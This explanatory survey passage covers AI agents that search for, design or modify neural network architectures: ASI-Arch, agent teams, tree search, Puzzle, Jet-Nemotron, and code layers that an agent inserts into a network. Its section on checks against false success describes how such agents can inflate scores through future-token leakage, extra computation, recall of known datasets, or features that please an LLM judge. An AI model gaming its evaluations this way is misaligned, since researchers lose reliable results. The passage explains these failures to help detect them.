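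Agents can also work with a fixed set of parts. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) built AIRA-Compose, which arranges known building blocks, and AIRA-Design, which writes new mechanisms. AIRA-Compose gave 11 agents 24 hours to test networks with a few million parameters, then enlarged the best designs to as many as 3 billion. This produced 14 architectures, some based on transformers and others mixing transformer and Mamba layers. Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* reports that, at a billion parameters and with a fixed amount of training text, the best transformer-based design was 2.4% more accurate than Llama 3.2 and the best mixed design was 3.8% more accurate. It also reports that AIRA-Design's mechanisms came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results on two long-text tasks. The system with less freedom therefore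 produced the better results, though the two systems worked on different tasks.

### ASI-Arch's 1,773 experiments

ASI-Arch searched for better forms of linear attention. In an ordinary transformer, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention updates a fixed-size memory after each token, so doubling the length only doubles the work, but it is hard to keep the useful parts of a long text in a small memory. The baseline was DeltaNet, a human-made design that corrects what the memory already holds instead of just adding to it.

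For each experiment, the system picks a parent from its ten best designs and four more examples from the next forty. It also retrieves three notes from a library of about 150, which Xu, Liu and colleagues compiled from about 100 papers. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 then write the idea and the code in a single pass, because a separate programmer might implement something other than the designer meant. After training, o3 compares the design's results with those of its parent and siblings and writes an analysis for later rounds.

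The system ranks designs by a fitness score:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\Big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\Big]$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{loss}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}$ are a design's improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark accuracy. The function $\sigma$ maps each improvement to the range from 0 to 1, so that a huge gain on one measure can't dominate the total. A language model judges the design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty and gives it a rating $s$ from 1 to 10, which the system converts to $J = (s-1)/9$.

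Suppose a design scores 0.8 for loss and 0.7 for benchmarks, and the judge rates it 7. Then $J$ is 0.67 and the fitness is 0.72. A rating of 10 would raise the fitness to 0.83 without any change in the network's performance. The judge's instructions set DeltaNet at 5 and its human-made successor, Gated DeltaNet, at 10, the maximum, so a candidate judged better than Gated DeltaNet could get no more credit than one judged equal to it.

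After about 900 experiments, most leading designs were on the flat part of $\sigma$, where further gains hardly change the score, so the judge's rating counted for more. Xu and colleagues intended this, and they cite the steady rise in the judge's ratings as evidence that the search moved towards more refined designs. But the ratings would also rise if the agents were getting better at adding features that raise them without improving the designs. The benchmark scores of the final networks are better evidence because they are measured without the judge.

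The system narrowed the designs down in three stages:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Designs trained | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | – |

The first stage took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or five to six per experiment, and the whole project took about 20,000. Three quarters of the designs passed the first stage by beating DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues call the 105 designs that passed the second stage state-of-the-art. These also beat Gated DeltaNet at that size.

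Tests of small networks were better for identifying decent designs than for ranking them. Among the 105 designs, HyenaMAFR had the highest average benchmark score at 20 million parameters, 40.7%, but reached only 43.4% at 340 million. The best design at 340 million, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, scored 44.6% at that size but only 37.0% at 20 million. Part of the mismatch is probably noise, since the small networks were tested on only 500 questions per benchmark.

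### Results on new benchmarks

The five finalists took 14 accuracy tests. Eight of these had guided the search and six were new. The table gives each model's difference from DeltaNet in percentage points:

| Model | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | −0.67 | −0.46 | −0.58 |
| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
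| HierGateNet | +0.83 | +0.66 | +0.75 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +0.68 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| PathGateFusionNet | +0.86 | −0.11 | +0.44 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | −0.02 | +0.19 | +0.07 |

The headline result is FusionGatedFIRNet's overall gain of 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's. Its gain on the new tests was only a sixth of its gain on the tests used in the search. Among the new tests, it gained 1.9 points on BBQ, which measures social bias, and 1.2 on reading comprehension from school exams, but lost 0.6 on science questions and 1.7 on QA4MRE, another reading test, where all five finalists did worse than DeltaNet. The spacing of the QA4MRE scores suggests that the test has 120 questions, so a loss of 1.7 points would be two questions. Nearly a third of the overall gain comes from one test used in the search, WinoGrande, where the design gained 4.3 points.

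Gated DeltaNet's result is another reason for caution. It beat DeltaNet at 340 million parameters but lost at 1.3 billion, mostly because of a 6.6-point drop on one test of yes/no questions. A single test can move the average by half a point, so a lead of less than one point is fragile. The perplexity results are more consistent, as all five finalists predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet, with perplexities between 15.8 and 16.7 compared with 17.0.

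At 1.3 billion parameters, the new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. They processed prompts at little more than half of DeltaNet's speed, about as fast as Mamba2. All the networks trained on the same amount of text, so the slower ones trained for longer. With equal time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text, which would probably have reduced the gap.

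### Familiar ingredients

All five finalists send information along several parallel paths, such as a short-range convolution and DeltaNet's memory, and use learned gates to mix the results. HierGateNet sets a minimum share for each path so that the gates don't stop using any of them, a collapse that also affects mixtures of experts. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path an independent gate, so opening one path doesn't close another.

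Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each component of the designs to its source. It attributed 51.7% of components to the library of papers, 38.2% to analyses of earlier experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the share from analyses of experiments rose to 44.8% and the share from original ideas fell to 6.6%. The successful designs mostly combined gates and convolutions and rarely used exotic mechanisms, such as those borrowed from physics. So, at least in this search, the designs stayed close to the existing literature even though the agents could write any code.

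The system summarised its 105 best designs as general rules and applied them to three other efficient architectures, each with 340 million parameters. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, which resembles DeltaNet, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2.

The July 2025 version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the DeepMind program that defeated a champion at Go. The later version has a plainer title and adds experiments with newer language models. In two new runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each producing 120 results, the best designs scored 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3. A run that used a library of papers compiled by GPT-5.5 reached 2.55, so the loop doesn't seem to depend on people choosing the papers. These totals still include the judge's rating.

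In *ASI-Evolve*, the same group (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) also used the loop to clean training data, which raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points, and to design reinforcement-learning algorithms. The paper's architecture results come from the same 1,773 experiments, so they are not an independent confirmation.

### A team of agents with different backgrounds

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) reported a search with far fewer experiments. Its 16 agents all ran on GPT-6 Astra, but each had a profile in a different discipline. One profile explained how to tell isolated outliers from lasting changes, as in Bayesian filtering, and another was about which questions a summary of limited size must be able to answer. Each agent kept private notes and could read a shared record of proposals and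 results.

The team had 80 turns. Each agent took one of the first 16, and a formula then decided which agent would go next:

$$A_i = \bar r_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log \sum_k N_k}{N_i}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is agent $i$'s average reward, $N_i$ is the number of turns it has had, and $c$ sets how much to favour agents with few turns. Both the average and the count give more weight to recent turns. Suppose the agents' counts add up to 30 and $c$ is 0.1. An agent with an average reward of 0.10 over five turns scores 0.18, while an agent with 0.02 from one turn scores 0.20 and goes next.

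An agent earns a reward only if its design beats the team's best so far. The comparison uses the average measured improvement over the baseline in text prediction, common-sense questions and retrieval (finding a fact hidden in a long text). Two agents review each proposal before training, but no language model rates the designs. Each training step must also take less than 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. Designs that need more computation train on less text, so that all of them use the same total computation.

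The best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), appeared on turn 68. Its baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, stores associations in a grid of numbers, and what it retrieves depends on the query. CFDN adds a list of numbers that contributes the same information to the result for every query, and it updates this list before the grid. Suppose the memory should return 10 for some token but returns 6. If the list corrects half of the error, CFDN then updates the grid using the remaining error of 2 instead of the original 4.

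The agents arrived at this order after trying the opposite one. An agent with expertise in linear attention had proposed the shared list, and two others refined it. The next version updated the grid first, which improved text prediction but weakened retrieval and common-sense answers, so an agent with a background in predictive representations reversed the order.

At 150 million parameters, the full tests were less favourable than the scores that had guided the search. CFDN's retrieval score rose from 28.9% to 50.0% on the quick test used in the search, but only from 25.8% to 29.8% on the full one. Its common-sense accuracy rose slightly on the quick test and fell slightly on the full one. Liu, An and colleagues then trained it at 1.3 billion parameters, alongside the baseline and two other human-made designs:

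| | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention | Gated DeltaNet-2 | CFDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (billions) | 100.0 | 99.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 16.27 | 16.05 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense accuracy | 53.7% | 53.9% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Retrieval, artificial texts | 55.0% | 59.1% | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| Retrieval, real texts | 33.2% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 33.4% |

CFDN came first on every measure and, unlike ASI-Arch's finalists, used the same amount of training computation as the designs it was compared with. However, its leads over the next-best design were small. On artificial retrieval, its advantage over Gated DeltaNet-2 fell from 4.0 points at the smaller model size to 0.4 at the larger one.

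Liu, An and colleagues also repeated the search with parts of the team's organisation removed. The full team's best design scored 1.04 on the combined measure, where the baseline scores 0. The best score was 0.54 without the disciplinary profiles, 0.56 without private notes, and 0.76 with equal turns for all agents. The team without profiles never improved on the design it found on turn 22. Each version seems to have been run only once, and a search's best score depends partly on luck, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

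When the team scored designs only on text prediction, the search led to one with much better perplexity (46.4 instead of 52.3) on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. But that design was worse on Wikipedia text, common-sense questions and retrieval. Karpathy's autoresearch also uses text prediction as its only measure, so its improvements may not carry over to other abilities.

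### Why agents stall

The team without disciplinary profiles stopped improving early. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) studied this problem in detail in a longer experiment, reported in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They gave one agent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours to improve an unusual image classifier, whose attention compares channels (the network's feature maps) instead of positions in the image. The agent ran about 100 experiments, one at a time.

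On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 26.9 points, from 69.7% to 96.6%. The agent's first accepted idea, adding a small feedforward network to each attention block, contributed 21.4 points, or 79.5% of the total. Ordinary transformers already have this component, so the largest gain came from restoring a standard part that the starting architecture lacked. Progress slowed quickly during the first 42 experiments:

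| Experiments | Ideas accepted | Average gain per accepted idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 points |

The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers, allowed it to change code and asked it for new mechanisms. The share of experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose by another 1.5 points. Because the researchers made these three changes at once, it's unclear which of them helped.

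Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to their own procedure. After each experiment, the agent kept the change if it improved accuracy and otherwise reverted it. This is a greedy search, which can only move to a better neighbouring design. Suppose one change lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and another by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.5. The agent would revert the first, then revert the second, and never try the combination. It also could not return to an older design and develop that instead.

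Some of the caution seems to come from the language model. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. In the last phase, on ImageNet, it accepted two of 18 ideas and gained 0.26 points. It wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the current design.

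Settings that had worked earlier could also hold the agent back later. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100 with a larger network. The agent kept its old settings until a person told it to tune them again. These findings come from one run of one agent on one problem, and another run might stall at a different point or find its largest gain later.

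In *EvoTreeNAD*, Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for greedy search. Their system keeps every design in a family tree and returns to the root each time to choose which branch to develop next. It values a branch by the average of its best members, for example the top half. A branch with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 then has a value of 0.85, and a branch with four scores of 0.6 has a value of 0.6. A plain average would favor the second branch, even though the first contains the two best designs.

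They compared four strategies on CIFAR-10, with three runs of 100 experiments each:

| Strategy | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | 96.71% | 96.59–96.94% |
| Greedy continuation from the best new design | 96.77% | 96.34–97.06% |
| Family tree with plain averages | 96.32% | 95.66–96.81% |
| Family tree with averages of the best members | 97.25% | 97.11–97.39% |

Greedy continuation was barely better than independent proposals, so building on earlier designs brought little benefit without a good rule for choosing among them. In longer searches, EvoTreeNAD's best design reached an error of 2.05%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS, but used about twice as many weights as the DARTS network. A smaller design, with fewer weights than the DARTS network, reached 2.38%. The search for the best design took 0.63 GPU-days. The comparison with DARTS is less reliable than the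 results in the table because Yu and colleagues took the DARTS error from its original publication, which used a different training procedure.

### What conventional search still adds

Another response to stalling is to switch to a conventional search. AgentNAS, the system in which Jeong and colleagues compared three search methods, does this in three phases. First, a language model proposes and tests up to 160 designs. The model then divides the best design into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Finally, regularized evolution tests up to 160 combinations. Evolution is better suited to testing how separate choices work together than an agent, which tends to propose one complete design after another.

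AgentNAS achieved the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, ahead of published search methods and expert designs. Most of this advantage came from the first phase, whose starting architectures alone beat the best published result on 10 tasks. Some of the advantage could reflect better training settings, which the language model also chose. To test this, Jeong and colleagues kept the language model's first architecture and let the model tune only the settings. On Spherical, which involves classifying images projected onto a sphere, this lowered the error from 77.3% to 68.4%. Searching over architectures and settings together lowered it to 45.1%.

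The conventional search then reduced the error on Spherical from 45.08% to 38.71%, its largest gain. That run was lucky, because over ten runs with different random seeds the average error fell only from 47.4% to 45.2%. Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks in this way, and the search brought a statistically significant gain on three of them.

On Darcy Flow, a task of predicting how a fluid moves through a porous material, the search raised the error from 0.005 to 0.006. On DeepSea, a task with DNA sequences, it raised the error from 0.26 to 0.28. AgentNAS could have returned the starting architecture in both cases, but the researchers excluded that option from the final results so that a failed search would be visible. The search failed on Darcy Flow because every alternative that the language model wrote for the main layers kept the same central operation, so evolution had no meaningful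 choice there. On a task of predicting the results of chess games, the alternatives were more varied, and the search added gates and local convolutions to designs that lacked them.

The second phase also needs a capable language model. With the open-weight Qwen3.6, the starting architectures were good, but some of the alternatives were defective, and the search made the result worse on five of six tasks. Conventional search is therefore most useful once an agent has stopped improving, if the agent can write varied options that work.

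### Checks against false success

An agent that can write any code can also raise its score without improving the network. This can happen by accident, because a search keeps whatever scores well, including code with errors. In language models, the most serious of these errors is leakage from later tokens. A model learns to predict each token from those before it, but training processes the whole text at once for speed, so the code must hide later tokens from each position. If it doesn't, the network can copy the next token instead of predicting it. Its training loss is then very low, but it is useless for writing text because the next token doesn't exist yet.

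A direct test for leakage is to change the later tokens and check whether the network's internal values for earlier tokens change. In "The capital of France is Paris", replacing "Paris" with "Rome" must leave the values for the first five words unchanged. ASI-Arch runs this test at 340 million parameters. At 20 million, it relies on code review and an automatic limit that discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. A small leak could stay within the limit and influence hundreds of later designs before the stricter test detected it. The limit would also discard a design that achieved such a low loss without leakage. Genesys checks for leakage before training, by analysing and running the code.

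An architecture can also score better by using more computation. ASI-Arch stops a training run only if it takes more than twice as long as the baseline, which explains how its finalists could be noticeably slower than DeltaNet. Liu, An and colleagues' search sets a stricter limit and keeps total computation equal, which removes most of this advantage.

A language model may also recognise a well-known dataset and reproduce a design from its training data. The resulting network can still be good, but it is weak evidence that the agent can solve new problems. Yu and colleagues therefore removed dataset names from their agents' prompts. Jeong and colleagues called the problem "TASK_X" in seven of their tasks and gave the agent little more than the form of the inputs and outputs, though it could still examine the data. The agent identified the true subject only for the chess task.

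Some false successes come from the choice of measure. The quick retrieval test in the CFDN search exaggerated the gain about fivefold. Inspecting the code would not have revealed this, but measuring the final design's gain on tests not used in the search does. Such tests also reduce selection bias, the tendency of the best of many noisy scores to be too high.

### Disclosures from frontier laboratories

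There is little published evidence that the leading companies use agent-designed architectures in their main models. The clearest disclosure concerns AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models. Xu, Mi and colleagues note that it has optimised the scheduling of work in data centres and the code for FlashAttention, a fast way of computing ordinary attention. These improvements make AI development more efficient, but they are not new architectures.

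The published tests also use much smaller models than the companies' main ones. The largest agent-designed networks described here have 3 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 uses 104 billion for each token. A company could have tested such designs at full size without publishing the results, so the lack of public evidence doesn't show that nobody uses them.

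## Changing a network that is already trained or still training

Meta trained its language model Llama-3.1-70B on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. Hardly anyone can afford to repeat that for each new architecture, so engineers often alter a trained or partly trained network and keep most of its weights. The alteration can destroy what the network learned. Some changes avoid this because the new network computes exactly the same function as the old one. Others approximate the old function by training new parts to imitate the parts they replace. In the most recent experiments, a language-model agent adds new parts while the network is still training.

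### Widening a layer

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, showed how to widen a layer without changing the network's output. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and its hidden units turn negative numbers into zero. With invented weights and inputs of 2 and 1, it computes:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 1\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1) = 3, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 3\cdot 2 - 2\cdot 1) = 4$$

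$$y = 2h_1 + 5h_2 = 26$$

To add a third hidden unit, the method copies $h_2$ along with its incoming weights, 3 and −2. The copy $h_3$ then equals $h_2$ for every input. If both kept the outgoing weight of 5, the output would rise to 46, so the method halves that weight for each of them:

$$y = 2\cdot 3 + 2.5\cdot 4 + 2.5\cdot 4 = 26$$

The same holds for any other input, because $2.5h + 2.5h = 5h$. In a real network, the method copies many randomly chosen units at once. If a unit ends up with three copies, each copy gets a third of the original outgoing weight.

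The network now has nine weights instead of six, but it can't do anything new until it trains further. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same updates, so they would stay identical and the extra unit would be wasted. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, makes them diverge. Without dropout, Chen and colleagues add a little noise to the copied weights, so the new network's output only approximately equals the old one's. If noise changes the copy's first incoming weight from 3 to 3.01, the output in the example becomes 26.05.

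### Adding a layer

A new layer can start as an identity layer, which passes its input on unchanged. Each of its units has a weight of 1 from the matching unit below and 0 from all the others. In the example, the hidden values 3 and 4 come out as 3 and 4. The function that turns negative numbers into zero doesn't change them, since the previous layer has already removed any negative numbers. No noise is needed, and training can freely move the weights away from 1 and 0.

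This doesn't work with every kind of unit. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.98 would leave the new layer as 0.73. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes that tanh, another common function, has the same problem. If the network uses batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using averages over a batch of examples, the new layer also has to undo the rescaling. Chen and colleagues estimate the necessary averages by running training data through the network, so the match is only as accurate as those estimates.

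Chen and colleagues tested widening on Inception, an image classifier, starting from a version with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers. After widening to the standard size, the network needed about three million batches to reach its final accuracy. A network of the same size with random starting weights needed about five million and ended up equally accurate. The saving is only worthwhile if the smaller network already exists, because otherwise it has to be trained first. They also made networks larger than the standard Inception, one of which reached 78.5% on ImageNet, a record at the time. They didn't train these larger networks from scratch for comparison, so the record may be due to size alone.

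### Turning a dense network into a mixture of experts

In a dense language model, every token uses all the weights. Copying can also convert such a model into a mixture of experts, a conversion that engineers call upcycling. They replace a feedforward layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately) with several identical copies of itself, and add a router with random weights. If every expert computes the same function $E$ and the router's shares $G_i$ add up to 1, then

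$$\sum_i G_i\,E(x) = E(x)\sum_i G_i = E(x)$$

The output therefore stays the same whichever experts the router picks. However, some routers calculate shares for all the experts and then keep only the largest few. If the shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and two experts were active, the layer's output would shrink to 70% of its original size.

The copies diverge without added noise because they process different tokens. At first, the prediction error doesn't train the router, because the experts are identical and exchanging one for another doesn't change the output. The upcycled model also takes more resources to run, since eight copies need eight times the memory of the original layer and using two per token doubles its computation.

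Splitting the layer saves computation instead. A feedforward layer's output is a sum of contributions from its hidden units, so engineers can divide the units into groups and treat each group as an expert. Suppose four groups contribute 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5 to some value. Running all of them gives the original 10, and running only the first two gives 9 with half the computation. The approximation works well only if the router can predict which groups contribute most for each token.

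### Searching for a faster version of a finished model

Most changes to finished models are meant to make them cheaper to run, which usually rules out an exact match. NVIDIA's Puzzle takes a trained language model and searches for a faster one that behaves almost the same. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, applied it to the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-70B, whose 80 layers each have an attention part and a feedforward part. They allowed six options for the attention part. These include the original, versions that store less information about earlier tokens, a single linear layer, and nothing at all. The nine options for the feedforward part include widths down to about 10% of the original. That makes 54 combinations per layer and about $10^{138}$ possible models, so Puzzle works on one block at a time:

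1. It trains each replacement to imitate the original part, using the inputs that the original receives. Attention and feedforward replacements train separately, which leaves at most 15 options to train per layer instead of 54.
2. It measures how much time and memory each replacement needs on the processor that will run the model.
3. It puts one replacement at a time into the original model and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change.
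4. A solver picks one option for each layer, keeping the total change as small as possible within the limits on speed and memory.
5. The assembled model trains as a whole to imitate the original.

The training loss in step 1 is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{average of } (r - o)^2}{\text{average of } o^2}$$

Here $o$ is the original part's output and $r$ is its replacement's. A loss of 0 means perfect imitation, and a loss of 1 means the replacement does no better than a part that outputs only zeros.

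With a time limit $T$, the solver's problem in step 4 is

$$\min_x \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le T, \quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every layer } i$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if layer $i$ uses option $j$ and 0 otherwise, $t_{ij}$ is that option's running time, and $d_{ij}$ is the change it causes in the predictions. Limits on memory have the same form. Here is an invented case with two layers and a limit of 11 milliseconds:

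| Option | Layer 1: time | Layer 1: change | Layer 2: time | Layer 2: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 ms | 0 | 10 ms | 0 |
| Half width | 6 ms | 0.02 | 6 ms | 0.05 |
| Skip | 0 ms | 0.30 | 0 ms | 0.06 |

With both layers halved, the network would take 12 ms, which is too slow. The solver keeps layer 1 whole and skips layer 2, for a total of 10 ms and a change of 0.06. For the real model, it finds a good solution within seconds.

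Adding up the changes assumes that the replacements don't make each other's errors worse. They may well, because each one was trained on inputs from the original model and now receives the output of other replacements. Step 5 repairs some of this damage. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the original model scored 81.7%, the assembled model scored 78.4% before step 5, and the final model scored 80.2%.

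The final model, Nemotron-51B, kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy on average across the benchmarks, but only 93.4% of its score on one summarisation test. It produced between 1.76 and 2.17 times as many tokens per second on each processor, depending on the lengths of the input and output. Step 5 used 45 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the number used to train Llama. The model's performance fell on texts longer than 64,000 tokens. A related model, trained on another 10 billion tokens of longer texts, kept about 95% of its parent model's score at 128,000 tokens.

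Random choice did much worse than the solver here, although random search did almost as well as cleverer methods in some of the cell spaces described earlier. After 10 billion tokens of training, a random combination of the same replacement blocks at the same speed scored 66.0% on MMLU, against 79.7% for the solver's choice. A simpler procedure that chose blocks one layer at a time reached 70.7% before step 5, compared with 78.4% for the solver. Picking the blocks with the most weights gave 23.1%, no better than guessing.

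The solver left a run of middle layers intact and made its cuts in the layers before and after them. It removed attention completely from some layers but never removed a whole feedforward part, even under strict speed requirements.

### Replacing attention in Jet-Nemotron

*Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu et al., 2025), also from NVIDIA, changed only the attention layers of a small trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and froze the feedforward weights during the search. Full attention stores information about every earlier token, so generating long texts takes a lot of memory. Linear attention avoids this but can lose details. A few full-attention layers can make up for that loss if they are in the right places.

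To find those places, Gu and colleagues gave each layer a linear-attention alternative, which turned the model into a supernet. At each training step, they picked paths at random and trained them to imitate the original model. They then searched for the best positions for a small number of full-attention layers. Only two layers were critical for MMLU and two or three for retrieval, not necessarily the same ones.

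The next steps were to compare existing linear-attention designs, add a new one called JetBlock, and search over the sizes of its parts. Accuracy changed as follows:

| After this step | MMLU | Mathematics | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.8% | 26.5% | 62.6% |
| Search for the positions of full attention | 55.8% | 31.2% | 66.6% |
| Choice among existing linear designs | 55.6% | 32.3% | 69.3% |
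| New design by the researchers | 56.3% | 32.8% | 69.9% |
| Search over sizes | 58.1% | 34.9% | 70.4% |

The researchers' own new design added less than one point on each measure. The two automated searches together added 4.8 points on MMLU and 6.8 on mathematics. In the search over sizes, nine versions with 1.62 to 1.98 billion parameters all ran at nearly the same speed because they stored the same amount of information about earlier text. The search could therefore add parameters with almost no loss of speed.

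The finished Jet-Nemotron-2B was more accurate than Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and generated text 47 times as fast when the text was 64,000 tokens long. It was only about 12 times as fast as Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model that Gu and colleagues started from, because that model was already about four times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They accept that their designs may not be the best ones for training from scratch, but argue that a design that fails when built into a trained model is unlikely to succeed when trained from scratch.

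NVIDIA still uses this kind of search. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how the Star Elastic method reduced a mixture-of-experts model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion, and its active parameters from 12 billion to 9 billion. The method first reorders parts of the network together with their connections, which leaves the output unchanged. A small trainable component, the "architecture router", then learns which parts to mask. One of its training losses rewards imitating the original model, and the other penalises missing the target size. Only the imitation loss trains the model's own weights. The engineers chose the target size based on the available memory and the expected workload, and kept the number of experts per token fixed.

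### Programs as layers

NVIDIA's searches all choose from options that people listed in advance, while doubleAI's agent writes its own additions, the code layers mentioned in the first section. doubleAI reported the experiments in a blog post on November 6, 2026. It describes the results as early, and there seems to be no paper or outside replication yet.

Code layers are meant to address a weakness of gradient descent, which fits statistical patterns well but tends to learn shortcuts that hold only on the training data. A program applies the same rule to every input, including inputs of a size the network has never seen. Ordinary training can't insert a program because it only adjusts existing weights in small steps.

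网易's *AI亲手改写Transformer架构！DeepSeek自我改造暴涨7分* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the procedure for nanochat, a small language model with 12 layers. The agent first imagines a new module after each layer and calculates how the layer's output would have to change to reduce the error fastest. doubleAI calls this measure the phantom gradient. The agent then writes dozens of short functions, checks which one best matches the desired change, and adds it to the network behind a gate. In simplified form, the layer's output $h$ becomes

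$$h' = h + g\,c(h)$$

where $c$ is the new program and the gate $g$ starts at zero. The network's output is therefore unchanged at first, as with an identity layer, and training decides whether to open the gate. The phantom gradient helps to predict this. Suppose the error would fall if the first number in $h$ went up and the second went down, with slopes of −2 and 1. A program that outputs 3 and −1 gives the gate a slope of −2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = −7, so opening the gate reduces the error. A program that outputs 1 and 2 gives a slope of 0, and the gate initially stays shut. In one case on nanochat, training raised the gate from 0 to 0.58 within 100 steps.

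The agent added code layers three times during 1,500 training steps, and the prediction error fell each time. By the end, the gain was equivalent to about 15% more training. A control with scrambled code did no better than ordinary training, which is good evidence that the programs' content mattered and not just the extra layers.

One of the programs, about 20 lines long, lets the model learn from its mistakes within a single text. The correct next token is already known for earlier positions, so the program can calculate the model's errors there. It finds the 64 earlier cases most similar to the current one and uses them to correct the current prediction. This isn't the leakage described in the previous section, as long as the program reads only earlier tokens.

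In a second experiment, the model could look back only about 500 words but had to recall values that the text had assigned thousands of words earlier, so the agent wrote a layer to store them. According to 网易, the model scored 17 points higher when this layer was added partway through training than when it was included from the beginning. If that holds elsewhere, researchers can't judge such an architecture by training it from scratch, because its performance depends partly on when each part was added.

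### Unseen input sizes on CLRS-Text

CLRS-Text is a set of problems in which a model must carry out classical algorithms, such as sorting, on inputs written as text. A transformer that doubleAI trained on it did well at the input sizes it had seen but badly at sizes in between, as if it could sort lists of 8 or 12 numbers but not lists of 10. Training for twice as long didn't help. When code layers were added during training, accuracy at the unseen sizes rose from 33% to 79%. NetEase reports that accuracy across 30 algorithms rose from 55% to 84% after ten code layers were added.

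The gain is large, and the longer training run rules out the explanation that the network only needed more time. But these are textbook algorithms, and a coding agent's training data very likely included programs for them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a network can use a program it is given than that the network and coding agent together can discover an unknown rule.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acting on itself

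In the self-modification experiment from the first section, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash examined the internal states of its seven deepest layers while solving mathematics problems, looking for signals that a solution was about to go wrong. It then wrote a program that detects these signals and repeats that part of the calculation when they appear. Accuracy rose from 64% to 71% on problems from two 2026 contests, AIME and HMMT, without any change to the network's weights.

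The starting score is surprisingly low, since an older version of the model scored 96.7% on AIME alone in LayerLens' *DeepSeek V4 Flash on AIME 2026*. HMMT may be harder, but doubleAI probably also restricted the model, for example by limiting the length of its reasoning. If so, the result doesn't show that the model would improve without the restriction, when its AIME score has almost no room to rise.

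The size of the seven-point gain is also uncertain. If the two contests have about 60 problems in total, the gain amounts to about four problems. With one attempt per problem, chance alone would typically shift a score of 64% by about six points, although averaging many attempts would reduce this. Repeating calculations also takes extra computation, and the unmodified model might also have improved with a second try.

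### Editing weights instead

Agents can also change a network's weights without changing its architecture. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports on an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small Qwen model without using conventional training to generate the edits. Changing roughly 130,000 weights, about 0.016% of the total, raised the model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%.

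In *WeightCode* (2026), a language model writes a program that reads a network's weights and calculates new ones. One such program changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on unseen combinations of simple commands from 0% to 99.8%. The same program can edit other compatible networks without the language model. The edited network needs no extra code to run, whereas a code layer stays in the network and has to run with it.

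### Who decides on the change

The systems differ a good deal in how much they leave to people:

| System | What people decide | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Net2Net | Which layers to grow and by how much | Which units to copy, at random |
| Conversion to experts | The number of experts and how many are active | Which experts process each token |
| Puzzle | The options and the limits on speed and memory | Which option each layer uses |
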